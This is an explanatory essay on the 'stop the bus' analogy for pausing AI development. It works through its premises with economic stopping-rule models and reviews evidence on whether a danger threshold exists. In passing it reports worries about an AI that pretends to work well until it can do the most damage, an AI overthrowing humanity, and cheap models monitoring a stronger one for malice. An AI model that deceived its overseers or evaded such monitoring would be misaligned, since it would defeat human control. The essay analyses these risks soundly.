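# The "Stop the Bus" Cliff Analogy: The Case for Halting AI Development Before the Danger Threshold Is Known

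## What is the "stop the bus" analogy, and what does it claim?

The "stop the bus" analogy is an argument for ending the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI). It compares AI development to a bus driving toward a cliff in thick fog. Nobody aboard can tell how far away the edge is, so people who use the analogy conclude that the driver should brake now instead of waiting until the edge is visible.

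The argument comes from a debate about catastrophic risk from AI. Some AI researchers think that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves, and that this could lead to human extinction. For years few people outside a small technical field took the idea seriously, but that began to change after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The laboratories carried on. Some of the people who fear extinction have since asked for longer and stricter stops, and the bus analogy is one way of explaining why.

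### The story and its parts

A bus is carrying everybody in the world along a road that ends at a cliff. The fog is so thick that the driver can see only a few metres ahead. A passenger asks the driver to stop. The driver answers that the road has been fine so far and promises to brake as soon as the edge is visible. The passenger replies that in this fog, the driver may not see the edge until the front wheels are over it.

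The bus wording has no known author. Each part of the story stands for something in AI development:

| In the story | In the world |
| --- | --- |
| The bus | AI development as a whole |
| The passengers | Everyone, including people who never use AI |
| The driver | The companies that build the most capable systems, and the governments that could restrain them |
| The road | Rising capability: what AI systems are able to do |
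| The cliff | The danger threshold, a level of capability beyond which an irreversible catastrophe follows |
| The fog | Ignorance of where that level lies |
| The brakes | Policy: laws, treaties and companies' own commitments |

Distance along the road represents AI capability, not time, so a calendar date doesn't show how close the bus is to the edge. Driving more slowly delays the bus's arrival at the cliff but doesn't move the cliff. It helps only if somebody uses the extra time, for example to find out where the edge is or to build a bridge.

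The driver is the part of the analogy that fits AI worst. A bus has one driver and one brake pedal, while AI is being developed by several competing companies in different countries. In an April 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Max Tegmark: The Case for Halting AI Development*, Tegmark said he thought the heads of the big AI companies were idealistic people caught in a race, and that shareholders could replace any executive who slowed down alone. A driver who refuses to brake looks reckless or stupid, but these executives might keep going without being either.

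### What "cliff" and "stop" mean

In the analogy, the cliff is the danger threshold, a level of AI capability past which society cannot recover, so nobody can learn from the mistake and try again. Even a terrible accident caused by an AI system is only a pothole if society recovers from it.

That level need not coincide with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses a somewhat stronger definition, under which the AI substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Its authors, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide stop, expect human extinction if anyone builds such a system with anything like present methods. On their view, the edge lies no further along the road than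 superintelligence, but it could lie closer. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says there is a decent chance that development gets out of control once AI systems can automate all of AI research. The bus argument does not depend on which of these is right, only on there being some such level ahead.

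"Stop" could mean either a halt or a pause, because a stopped bus can start again. A halt ends the development of more capable AI, with no date set for resuming. A pause lasts for a fixed time or until developers meet a stated condition. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, which Tegmark said would let the laboratories coordinate on safety and give society time to adapt its incentives.

Actual proposals are not always easy to classify as a pause or a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to halt dangerous advances in capability until AI development can proceed without the risks they fear. This is a pause by the definitions above, because it includes a condition for resuming. But researchers might need decades to meet that condition, and might never meet it, so the pause would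 be hard to tell from a halt while it lasted. The proposal would also preserve access to current AI applications that are safe, which in the analogy means that the bus parks where it is and the passengers keep whatever they have picked up on the way.

The main alternative to stopping now is the conditional pause, in which developers commit to stopping when a named warning sign appears. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a clip from the same interview, Lex Fridman put to Tegmark a version that he attributed to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Developers would release systems often to learn from them, and would stop if they saw signs of human-level or superhuman intelligence. In the analogy, this is a driver who promises to brake as soon as the edge comes into view. Tegmark answered by listing lines that safety researchers had long advised developers not to cross, including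 two that developers had already crossed: teaching AI to write code and connecting it to the internet.

### Other vehicles, other cliffs

The best-known similar analogy uses a car. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on the methods behind modern AI, was using it by the autumn of 2024. Lowey (2024), in *AI development is like speeding in a car*, reported him telling a conference in Montreal that there might be a precipice behind the fog, and that science did not yet have the evidence to say either way. Bengio (2025), in *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, described the scenario in full. You are driving your loved ones up a newly built mountain road in fog, with steep slopes on either side and no signposts or guardrails. If you take a curve too fast, you may end up in a ditch or, at worst, go over a cliff, and some of your passengers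 are urging you to speed up.

Bengio's analogy resembles the bus analogy but differs from it in three ways. His road has ditches as well as cliffs, so some accidents are survivable. The danger comes from taking the curves too fast, whereas the bus is in danger because of how far it travels. Most importantly, his road continues past the dangerous stretches, and there may be something worth having at the end of it. On the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, the interviewer Robin Pomeroy recalled a version from Bengio's blog in which the driver hopes for a prize at the top.

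Bengio therefore asks for headlights and guardrails, in the form of "Scientist AI", a system he and his team are trying to design. It would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and it could check the actions other AI systems propose and block those that are too risky. He hopes it could eventually help people build a safe superintelligence. In the bus analogy, the road ends at the cliff, so these measures would do little except that good headlights would show the driver where to stop. Two people can therefore agree that fog hides the danger but disagree about what to do, depending on whether they think a passable road continues beyond it.

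*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's site, describes humanity as a runner, rather than a vehicle, sprinting toward a cliff edge in the dark and fog. Treating humanity as one person leaves out the question of who could make everyone stop, which is a weakness if the aim is to describe the real world. The page is more useful in explaining where the fog comes from. A chimpanzee's brain is very similar to a human one, only about four times smaller, and the page argues that an observer looking only at the brains would have struggled to say where between the two a species becomes able to walk on the moon. AI engineers are in a similar position, since they cannot predict a new system's specific capabilities before they run it. The fog therefore reflects the present state of the science. The page allows that if people understood exactly how intelligence works and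 how AI behaviour changes as capability grows, it might be feasible to "dance along the edge of the cliff".

In 2023, Tegmark spoke of an "out of control Express train" that was going to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person across the board, before anyone had worked out how to make one safe. He was confident that people could solve the safety problem given more time. His analogy did not include a cliff, but others have since added one.

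A train is so heavy that it keeps rolling for a long way after the driver brakes. The equivalent in AI is the stopping lag, the time between the decision to stop and the end of progress. Governments would have to negotiate an agreement, bring in the countries outside it and work out how to enforce it, and capability could keep rising in the meantime. If the lag is long enough, a driver who brakes on seeing the edge will still go over it. The train's brakes might also wear out during the journey, just as AI could become harder to stop as AI companies grow richer and more of the economy depends on their products. Both points can apply to a bus too, but a listener who pictures a city bus pulling up at a kerb will probably not think of either.

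Tegmark also used a cliff elsewhere in the Fridman interview. He said people were rushing toward it and ought to quit while they were ahead, a gambler's phrase which implies that they have gained so far. A little earlier, he had remarked on how much money there is to be made in AI. Together, the two remarks suggest a motive that the plain bus story lacks, which is that the driver keeps going because the trip has been profitable and the next stretch looks even more so.

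### The argument in five premises

Without the vehicles, the reasoning comes to this:

1. A danger threshold may exist.
2. Nobody can locate it beforehand.
3. Warnings may not come in time.
4. The gains from going on do not outweigh the risk.
5. Stopping is possible, and safer than going on.

Therefore AI developers should stop now.

Premise 1 uses the word "may", so a person can accept it while thinking the cliff unlikely. Premise 4 covers how likely the cliff has to be before anyone should act on it.

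Premises 2 and 3 sound alike but make different claims, one about the driver's map and the other about the view through the windscreen. The argument needs both, because the driver could travel safely with either a good enough map or a view of the edge from a long way off. Together they justify the word "now" in the conclusion, because they rule out any later point at which the driver could plan to brake with confidence. The title of an October 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, closely resembles the third premise. In the essay, Irving (2026) also put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

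Premise 4 weighs an estimate like that against the forgone gains, meaning the income, medicine and other benefits that people would lose or get later because development stopped. Some advocates treat the comparison as obvious. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, admits that nobody knows whether AI will take control and still finds that no objection outweighs the danger. The bus story also makes the premise look obvious, because the passengers have nowhere they need to be. If some of them were sick and there were a hospital a few miles further down the road, the listener would have to weigh the danger of driving on against their need for treatment.

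Premise 5 contains two claims that could fail separately: that the driver can stop the bus, and that stopping won't leave the passengers worse off. The first fails if the bus has no working brake. The second failure is hard to imagine on an ordinary road, but easier to imagine when other buses are driving alongside.

People disagree about different premises. Bengio accepts the first two and shares the alarm about speed, but he thinks researchers can make the road safe to drive, so he doesn't need premise 5's claim that stopping is safer than every way of continuing. The approach Fridman attributed to Altman depends on rejecting premise 3. Someone who expects machines to remain tools, however capable they become, will reject premise 1.

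The argument needs all five premises to be true, and the chance of that can't be higher than the chance of the least likely premise. It is usually lower. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59% sure of all five (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). The premises are somewhat correlated, since whatever makes a threshold hard to locate may also make its warning signs hard to read, and this raises the figure toward 90%. A false premise would not show that stopping is wrong, because people may want to stop AI for reasons that don't depend on a cliff, such as protecting jobs.

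## Why would an unknown danger threshold be a reason to stop?

A driver who doesn't know where the cliff is has enough reason to stop only if the passengers' expected loss from the next stretch of road is greater than their gain. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, since people often drive in fog and accept a small chance of dying on almost every journey. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, mostly in relation to the environment. A simple version of their models shows when an unknown threshold favours stopping, and how strongly.

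### When is one more step worth taking?

Let x be the level of AI capability. The model has four other parts:

- S(x) is the chance that the danger threshold lies beyond x, so that a bus stopping at x is safe.
- B(x) is the benefit people enjoy if development stops safely at x.
- L is the extra loss from a catastrophe, on top of losing B(x).
- h(x) is the hazard rate: the chance, per unit of x, of crossing the threshold at the next small step, given that the bus has not crossed it yet.

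A bus that stops at x keeps B(x) with probability S(x) and suffers the loss L otherwise. The expected value of stopping there is therefore

S(x) · B(x) − (1 − S(x)) · L

Now suppose the driver considers one more small step. If the bus survives, the passengers gain B′(x), the rate at which the benefit is growing. If it goes over, they lose what they already had as well as L, and the chance of that is h(x). So the step is worth taking only while

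B′(x) / (B(x) + L) > h(x)

The left side is the gain from the next step as a share of everything at stake, and the right side is the risk of losing it all. Since B(x) is in the denominator, passengers who have already gained a lot have more reason to be careful, which is why Tegmark's remark about quitting while ahead makes sense.

A parked bus is safe because the danger in the analogy comes from distance travelled, but AI may remain dangerous after development stops. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a regulator might pace AI companies, distinguishes two kinds of hazard. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. State hazard builds up every month that people keep running the system they have. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state hazard without reducing step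 hazard. A full stop ends the step hazard, but state hazard continues to build while people run existing systems.

Small hazards also add up. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over a year. The chance of a catastrophe within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

### A worked example

Suppose development stands at 30 on a scale that ends at 100, and the benefit equals the level reached, so B(x) = x. The driver is sure that a threshold exists and thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 100. Then S(x) is (100 − x)/70 and the hazard rate is 1/(100 − x). The hazard rises from 1 in 70 per unit at 30 to 1 in 10 at 90, because each safe stretch leaves less road where the cliff could be.

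The first case is L = 0, where the expected value is x(100 − x)/70, which is highest at x = 50. A driver who aims for 50 has a 29% chance of going over the cliff but averages 35.7, compared with 30 for staying put.

If the driver knew that the threshold was at 65, the middle of the range, the bus could go almost that far with no risk. Not knowing the threshold shortens the journey by 15 units and still leaves a 29% chance of disaster. Even thinner fog would help: if the driver knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 70, the best plan would be to stop at 60, again with no risk. A driver who always learned the exact threshold before setting off could stop just short of it and average about 65, nearly twice the 35.7 average in the fog.

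But L = 0 describes people who lose everything AI has given them and then carry on as before. Extinction would also take their lives and everything they value that didn't come from AI, so L must include those losses. As L grows, the best stopping point moves back toward 30, and if L is above 40, the bus should not move at all.

The driver might also doubt that there is a cliff. If there is a 50% chance that no cliff exists, the hazard rate falls to 1/(170 − x). The best stopping point with L = 0 is then 85, and staying put is best only if L exceeds 110.

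| What the driver believes | Extra loss L | Best stopping point | Risk of going over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold is at 65 | any | just short of 65 | none |
| Threshold is somewhere from 30 to 100 | 0 | 50 | 29% |
| Same | 20 | 40 | 14% |
| Same | above 40 | 30 | none |
| 50% chance of no threshold, otherwise as above | 0 | 85 | 39% |
| Same | 40 | 65 | 25% |
| Same | above 110 | 30 | none |

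Not knowing where the cliff is makes a driver stop sooner, but a driver who also doubts that there is a cliff will go further. The driver who thinks the road may be clear goes so much further that they accept a 39% risk, compared with 29% for the driver who is sure there is a cliff. Anyone making the bus argument therefore has to consider whether AI development has a danger threshold at all.

In this example, the bus should halt immediately if the chance that a threshold exists, multiplied by everything at stake (30 + L), is more than the 70 units still to be gained. A driver who puts the chance of a cliff at only 10% would need an L above 670, and at 1% it would have to exceed 6,970. Those figures aren't absurd if L represents the death of everyone alive, and they are easier to defend if it also includes the people who would have lived later. But the gains could also be much larger than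 70, so someone who expects AI to make human life many times better could accept everything about the fog and still choose to keep driving.

The example assumes that the danger begins right where the bus stands. If the driver were sure that the next 20 units were safe, it would make sense to drive them however large L was. So "nobody knows where the cliff is" is too weak a premise for stopping now, and the argument needs "it could be just ahead". A stopping lag makes this easier to satisfy. If the bus rolls on for 20 units after the driver brakes, then a driver who wants to come to rest at 50 has to brake at 30. (How long the lag would be for AI is a separate matter.)

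The numbers in this example are invented. Nobody can place today's AI at 30 out of 100, and an even spread of probability is only one way to represent uncertainty about the threshold. The hazard in the example also keeps rising, so it makes sense to stop at the first point where a further step isn't worth it. If the hazard were instead high for a while and then fell, perhaps because more capable AI helped researchers make AI safe, it could be worth driving through a dangerous stretch to reach a safer one, much as on Bengio's mountain road.

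### The ladder

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument with a ladder in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the passage that Transformer's *Book Review* quotes, competing AI companies are climbing the ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below it (10 billion dollars, 50 billion, 250 billion, 1.25 trillion). The top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top one.

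A risk-neutral climber cares only about the average payoff. Suppose the climber holds a prize W and the next rung is fatal with probability p. Climbing gives 5W with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so the climber should climb whenever 5(1 − p) is greater than 1, which means whenever the risk is under 80%.

The problem gets worse over several rungs. Suppose the fatal rung is equally likely to be any of the next ten. The risk is 10% on the first step, 11% on the second and 12.5% on the third, and it rises to 50% by the ninth. All nine risks are below 80%, so the climber takes all nine steps, and the chance that one of them kills everyone is 90%. The average payoff is about 195,000 times the starting prize, and all of it comes from the 10% of cases in which the climber survives.

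Almost nobody would endorse that plan. The calculation counts death only as losing the money. Adding an extra loss L for death lowers the acceptable risk to 4W/(5W + L). If L is 95 times the current prize, the climber should accept no more than a 4% risk. But the prize grows fivefold with each rung while L stays the same, so the acceptable risk rises to 17% on the next rung and 45% on the one after. Any fixed L eventually becomes too small to stop the climb.

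The result changes if each increase in wealth matters less than the last. Suppose each rung improves life by the same amount, and life at the bottom is worth ten times that amount. Then the climber should accept a risk of at most 1 in 11 on the first rung, 1 in 12 on the second, and less on each rung after that. The intuition against climbing therefore depends on how people value survival compared with ever greater abundance. The results of economic models that combine growth and extinction risk depend on the same comparison.

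The passage ends by predicting that "if we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains, we predictably die." That is correct for this ladder, because it certainly has a lethal rung, and a rule that always allows one more step will reach it sooner or later. This shows that the climbers need some rule for stopping, but not that the next rung is too dangerous. The ladder fits AI companies better than the bus does in one respect, which is that the company that reaches a rung collects the prize, while everybody shares the explosion. The company will therefore leave most of L out of its own calculations.

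### Never bet everything

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, a 2023 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion using a gambling example. A gambler starts with 1,000 dollars and can bet any amount, once a day, on a double-or-nothing coin flip that they guess correctly 75% of the time. Each dollar bet returns 1.50 dollars on average, so betting everything every day gives the highest average winnings. After five days that average is about 7,600 dollars, but the gambler has a 76% chance of having nothing left. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing repeated bets, the gambler would bet half their money each time.

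Alexander's lesson was to avoid staking everything at once, however good the bet. He thinks technology in general is an excellent bet, and that the world could have absorbed another Chernobyl or two in exchange for cheap nuclear power. Developing a technology that could destroy the world is different because it does stake everything. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50-50 chance of going well, some people die in accidents and the rest do fine. If they try ten technologies like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone survives is 1 in 1,024.

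That figure depends heavily on the 50-50 odds. If each of the ten bets had a 1% chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive all ten about 90% of the time. Alexander also didn't want to forbid every such bet. He pointed out that even the first vaccination carried a tiny chance of creating a pathogen that killed everybody, and he found the idea of a world that never tries to build AI depressing.

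Some readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that the Kelly rule maximizes expected utility only for people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. A gambler who valued every dollar equally should bet everything each day. These readers are right about the mathematics. The rule also causes a problem when applied literally to human survival. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone who followed the rule would have to refuse the vaccine. Alexander's exception for tiny risks shows that he wasn't relying on the formula.

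Another reader argued that the Kelly rule favours AI research, since it allows any number of small bets, and researchers could do some work, see how it goes, then do some more. Small bets work in a casino because a small stake caps the loss. Moving the bus a shorter distance towards the cliff makes that step less likely to be fatal, but everyone on board would still be lost if it went over.

A third reader argued that refusing a technology, rather than developing it, is the all-in bet, because research, unlike refusal, can proceed by degrees. But people can reverse a refusal, at least in principle, and economists have a theory of how to value that reversibility.

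### Waiting in order to learn

The theory began with decisions about land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the development can't be undone and people will later know more about its consequences. The French economist Claude Henry published on the same problem that year. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value, or quasi-option value in the environmental literature. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

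Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explained the idea with a two-period model, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Building on a valley now earns 2 in the first decade. After that, there is an 80% chance that the built-up valley is worth 10, and a 20% chance that it is worth −20 because the undeveloped valley turns out to have been precious. Building now is therefore worth 2 + 8 − 4 = 6 on average. A planner who waits a decade and learns nothing can still build then, but for an average of only 4. If the planner will know the answer by then, they can build only if the news is good, which raises the average to 8 and makes waiting better than building now. The option value is the difference between 8 and 4.

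As Fisher and Hanemann showed, a planner who ignores the chance of learning always understates the case for waiting. Building at once can still be the better choice. If building earned 5 in the first decade instead of 2, building at once would be worth 9, more than waiting. Arrow and Fisher argued that irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, which a planner must then weigh against the costs, but they did not claim that people should avoid every irreversible act.

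AI development can resume after a pause, but crossing the danger threshold would be irreversible. This favours a pause, provided that people learn something during it. How much they would learn is uncertain because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

How people learn also matters. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished independent learning, which happens whether or not anyone develops a resource, from dependent learning, which requires development. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down, but somebody has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

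Tegmark's disagreement with the view that Fridman attributed to Altman is partly about which kind of learning applies to AI. If developers have to build and release more capable systems to find out how such systems behave, stopping also stops the learning, but if researchers can learn what they need from existing systems, they would lose little knowledge by pausing. The first kind, dependent learning, is a weaker argument for continuing at a cliff than in an oil field, because an exploratory well is small compared with the coast, while an AI system built in order to learn could itself be beyond the threshold.

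Stopping can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD's account makes this point about policies and investments generally, using the example of fishing fleets, since an owner can't easily convert a trawler to another use. If stopping AI development delays the discovery of a drug, patients who die waiting for it won't benefit when development resumes.

### What surviving so far tells the driver

In the worked example, reaching 50 safely shows that the cliff isn't anywhere before 50. In the 1990s, Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel worked out what this kind of learning implies for environmental catastrophes. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, restate and generalize their result, which involves two levels. At the lower one, the target, the gain from one more step equals the hazard rate times the damage, which is the stopping rule above in other notation. At the higher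 one, people would choose to stop even if no catastrophe were possible. A society below the target should advance to it, one above the higher level should come back down, and one in between should stay where it is.

With L = 20 in the worked example, the target is 40. Suppose the driver only starts to think about cliffs at 60. The driver should stop there. Going further is a mistake, but so is reversing to 40, since the bus has already travelled safely to 60. This is about as close as the formal theory comes to the advice in the bus analogy, and it applies to any driver who has already gone further than a careful one would have.

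How much difference an unknown threshold makes depends on the case. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) adds an unknown tipping point to a computer model of climate and the economy, in which a policymaker learns where it might be by watching how the climate responds. The possibility of tipping lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C, which requires a substantial change in climate policy but not an immediate end to emissions.

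Their policymaker also had odds to work with. In the bus story, the fog may be so thick that nobody can say what the odds are, and many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones. *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016), by the same two economists, found that this aversion raised the best carbon tax only a little. The result may not carry over to extinction, but it suggests that not knowing the odds doesn't automatically make the case for stopping much stronger.

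Having survived so far doesn't prove that we are safe, because the catastrophe may take time to arrive. Liski and Salanié give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which would inevitably suffer catastrophic melting if warming passed some unknown temperature. The world may have passed it already, but the ice would melt too slowly for anyone to tell. They also describe a skater on thin ice. The first crack triggers the collapse, but the ice gives way only some time later. In their model nobody observes the crack, so a skater who is still upright can't conclude that the ice is sound.

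The "legacy of the past" is the chance that past steps have already triggered the catastrophe. Suppose that earlier advances had a 20% chance of crossing a threshold, and that the harm arrives after ten years on average, with the same chance in every year. After ten years without harm, the legacy falls from 20% to about 8%, and after twenty to about 3%. Years without harm are evidence of safety, but that evidence builds slowly, and a society that keeps advancing adds new risk faster than the old risk fades.

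AI might have such a delay. Alexander's essay describes the worry that a faulty AI would pretend to work well until it could do the most damage, so people might have installed millions of copies before anyone noticed. In that case, AI development would have passed the danger threshold some time before anyone knew.

In Liski and Salanié's model, delays can favour either caution or boldness. If pulling back would reduce the damage, a high legacy is a reason to retreat for a while and return once enough time has passed without a catastrophe. In their pandemic example, this means a strict lockdown that the government later relaxes. If pulling back would do little good, a high legacy makes the best policy bolder, because people may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. An AI catastrophe that kills everyone at any level of capability would fall into this second case, unless people could still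 prevent it after crossing the threshold, for instance by shutting down the dangerous systems. Liski and Salanié leave out this possibility by assuming that a triggered catastrophe always comes.

Tankov (2025) studied climate policy for cases where people can detect a tipping point only through noisy measurements. The best policy alternated between strong and weak restrictions as the perceived danger rose and fell. Applied to AI, this policy would look more like a series of pauses than a permanent halt.

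### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and regulators can argue for action under uncertainty by citing the precautionary principle, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. It says that governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that AI meets this standard because so many leading experts are alarmed, and that a government waiting for conclusive proof might act too late. It draws a comparison with the small island states that invoked the principle in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, when climate science was less settled than it is now.

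*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes a more exact defence of the principle by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin. They imagine a regulator choosing between an option with well-understood consequences and one whose consequences depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that counts only the known risks will make the second option look better than it is. Whether most surprises are unpleasant matters a great deal for AI, because people who expect the surprises to be new medicines would use the same reasoning to conclude that the second option is better than it looks.

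The Rio wording does not by itself justify a halt, because it asks only for cost-effective measures, and whether a halt would be cost-effective is in dispute. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses the principle in connection with whether AI systems can suffer, and raises two difficulties that also apply here. The version it considers requires only relatively cheap precautions. It also needs a probability at which the precautions begin, and people who are deeply uncertain can't tell whether that probability has been reached.

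A stronger version would forbid any action that might cause a catastrophe until somebody proves it safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle forbids everything, including the precautions, because every option carries risks. For example, a regulator who keeps a drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. He argued that people think the principle gives clear advice because they notice some risks and overlook others. But he accepted a narrower principle against catastrophes, provided that regulators also counted the costs and dangers of the precautions.

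Alexander's 2023 essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued that opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were preventing disasters, but made reactors so expensive that the world kept burning fossil fuels, which contributed to climate change. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, Alexander added the fear of overpopulation, which led to the forced sterilization of millions of people. He observed that advocates claim a 5 to 10% chance of disaster for many causes, such as falling sperm counts and dying insects, and that most people wait for firmer evidence. He thought that without this habit, societies would have overturned everything dozens of times for disasters that never came. The same habit left them unprepared for COVID in early 2020. He still judged AI more worrying than most of the other causes, and thought it especially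 important to act early because a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to respond later.

The stopping rule can account for Sunstein's objection with one change. Let g(x) be the amount by which the next step reduces the risk of other catastrophes of the same size, such as a pandemic that more capable AI would help to prevent. The rule then uses the net hazard, h(x) − g(x), in place of h(x). At the start of the worked example, h is 1 in 70, or about 1.4% per unit. If each unit of progress also removed 2 percentage points of extinction risk from other sources, continuing would be safer than stopping, and a larger L would strengthen the case for continuing.

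## Does AI development have such a threshold?

The worked example showed that a driver who doubts there is a cliff should travel further than one who is sure of it, so the bus argument depends heavily on its first premise. That premise combines two claims. The first is that the danger arrives at a point, so a system just short of it is fairly safe and a system just past it is not. The second is that nobody can undo the damage. Either claim could be false while the other is true. Extinction is permanent even when it is gradual, and survivors can rebuild after a sudden earthquake.

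### The case for an edge

People who expect an edge first point out that machines can keep improving past human level. Bensinger and colleagues use the board game Go as an example. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, needed three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to outplaying every human. If AI research follows the same pattern, developers will spend little time with systems about as good as a person.

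Feedback could create a threshold in AI development, though fast progress alone would not. An AI that speeds up AI research helps build a better AI, which speeds up research further. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Suppose each improvement leads to another one r times as large. The total is then 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. At r = 0.5, feedback doubles the original improvement, and at r = 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. At r = 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something else runs short, such as computer chips. A small rise in r could therefore turn ordinary progress into runaway progress, and the research that caused the rise might look like any other.

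Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to nuclear reactors, partly because reactors have a threshold of this kind. They also compare it to space probes, whose defects often show up only after launch, when engineers can no longer reach the probe to fix them. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure would kill the people who were supposed to learn from it. They think tests of weaker systems reveal as little about a superintelligence as tests on Earth reveal about how a spacecraft will perform near Mars.

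Their website uses a comparison of chimpanzee and human brains to explain the fog, and they also mean it as evidence of an edge. The comparison shows that a modest difference in brains can matter enormously, but it doesn't show that the difference arrives suddenly, since the change from one to the other took millions of years.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to comparisons like this. They argue that humans are powerful mainly because of their tools and knowledge. People who lived before modern technology had almost the same biology as we do but far less control over their surroundings. This is a good reason to think intelligence alone doesn't confer power quickly. It is less reassuring about AI, because an AI system starts with much of the knowledge that humans took a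 long time to accumulate.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the legal website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) finds that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give a superintelligence goals that are safe for humans, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If safe goals are easy to instil, passing human level need not be dangerous. If a hostile AI could lose, humanity could survive its first attempt to take over. Kraus suggests, for example, that cheap AI models could read everything a more powerful one writes and look for signs of malice.

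The third question is the most relevant to whether a threshold exists. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp divide between AI systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to kill everyone, but Kraus finds no clear reason for this assumption in their book. If there is no such divide, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Kraus still thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

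### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The feedback that could produce a clean break has at least begun. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how fast Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was improving them. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing.

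METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

These figures are very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, which may not represent messier work. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

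Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

1. Capability grows through better methods and through more computing power for training. If the two normally contribute equally and only the methods speed up, progress in methods must triple to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
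2. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so methods that improve two to three times as fast need four to nine times as much labour.
3. The easiest ideas go first. After months of faster progress, keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

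Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which is close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) warned that its sample and framing made the results poor evidence, and that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

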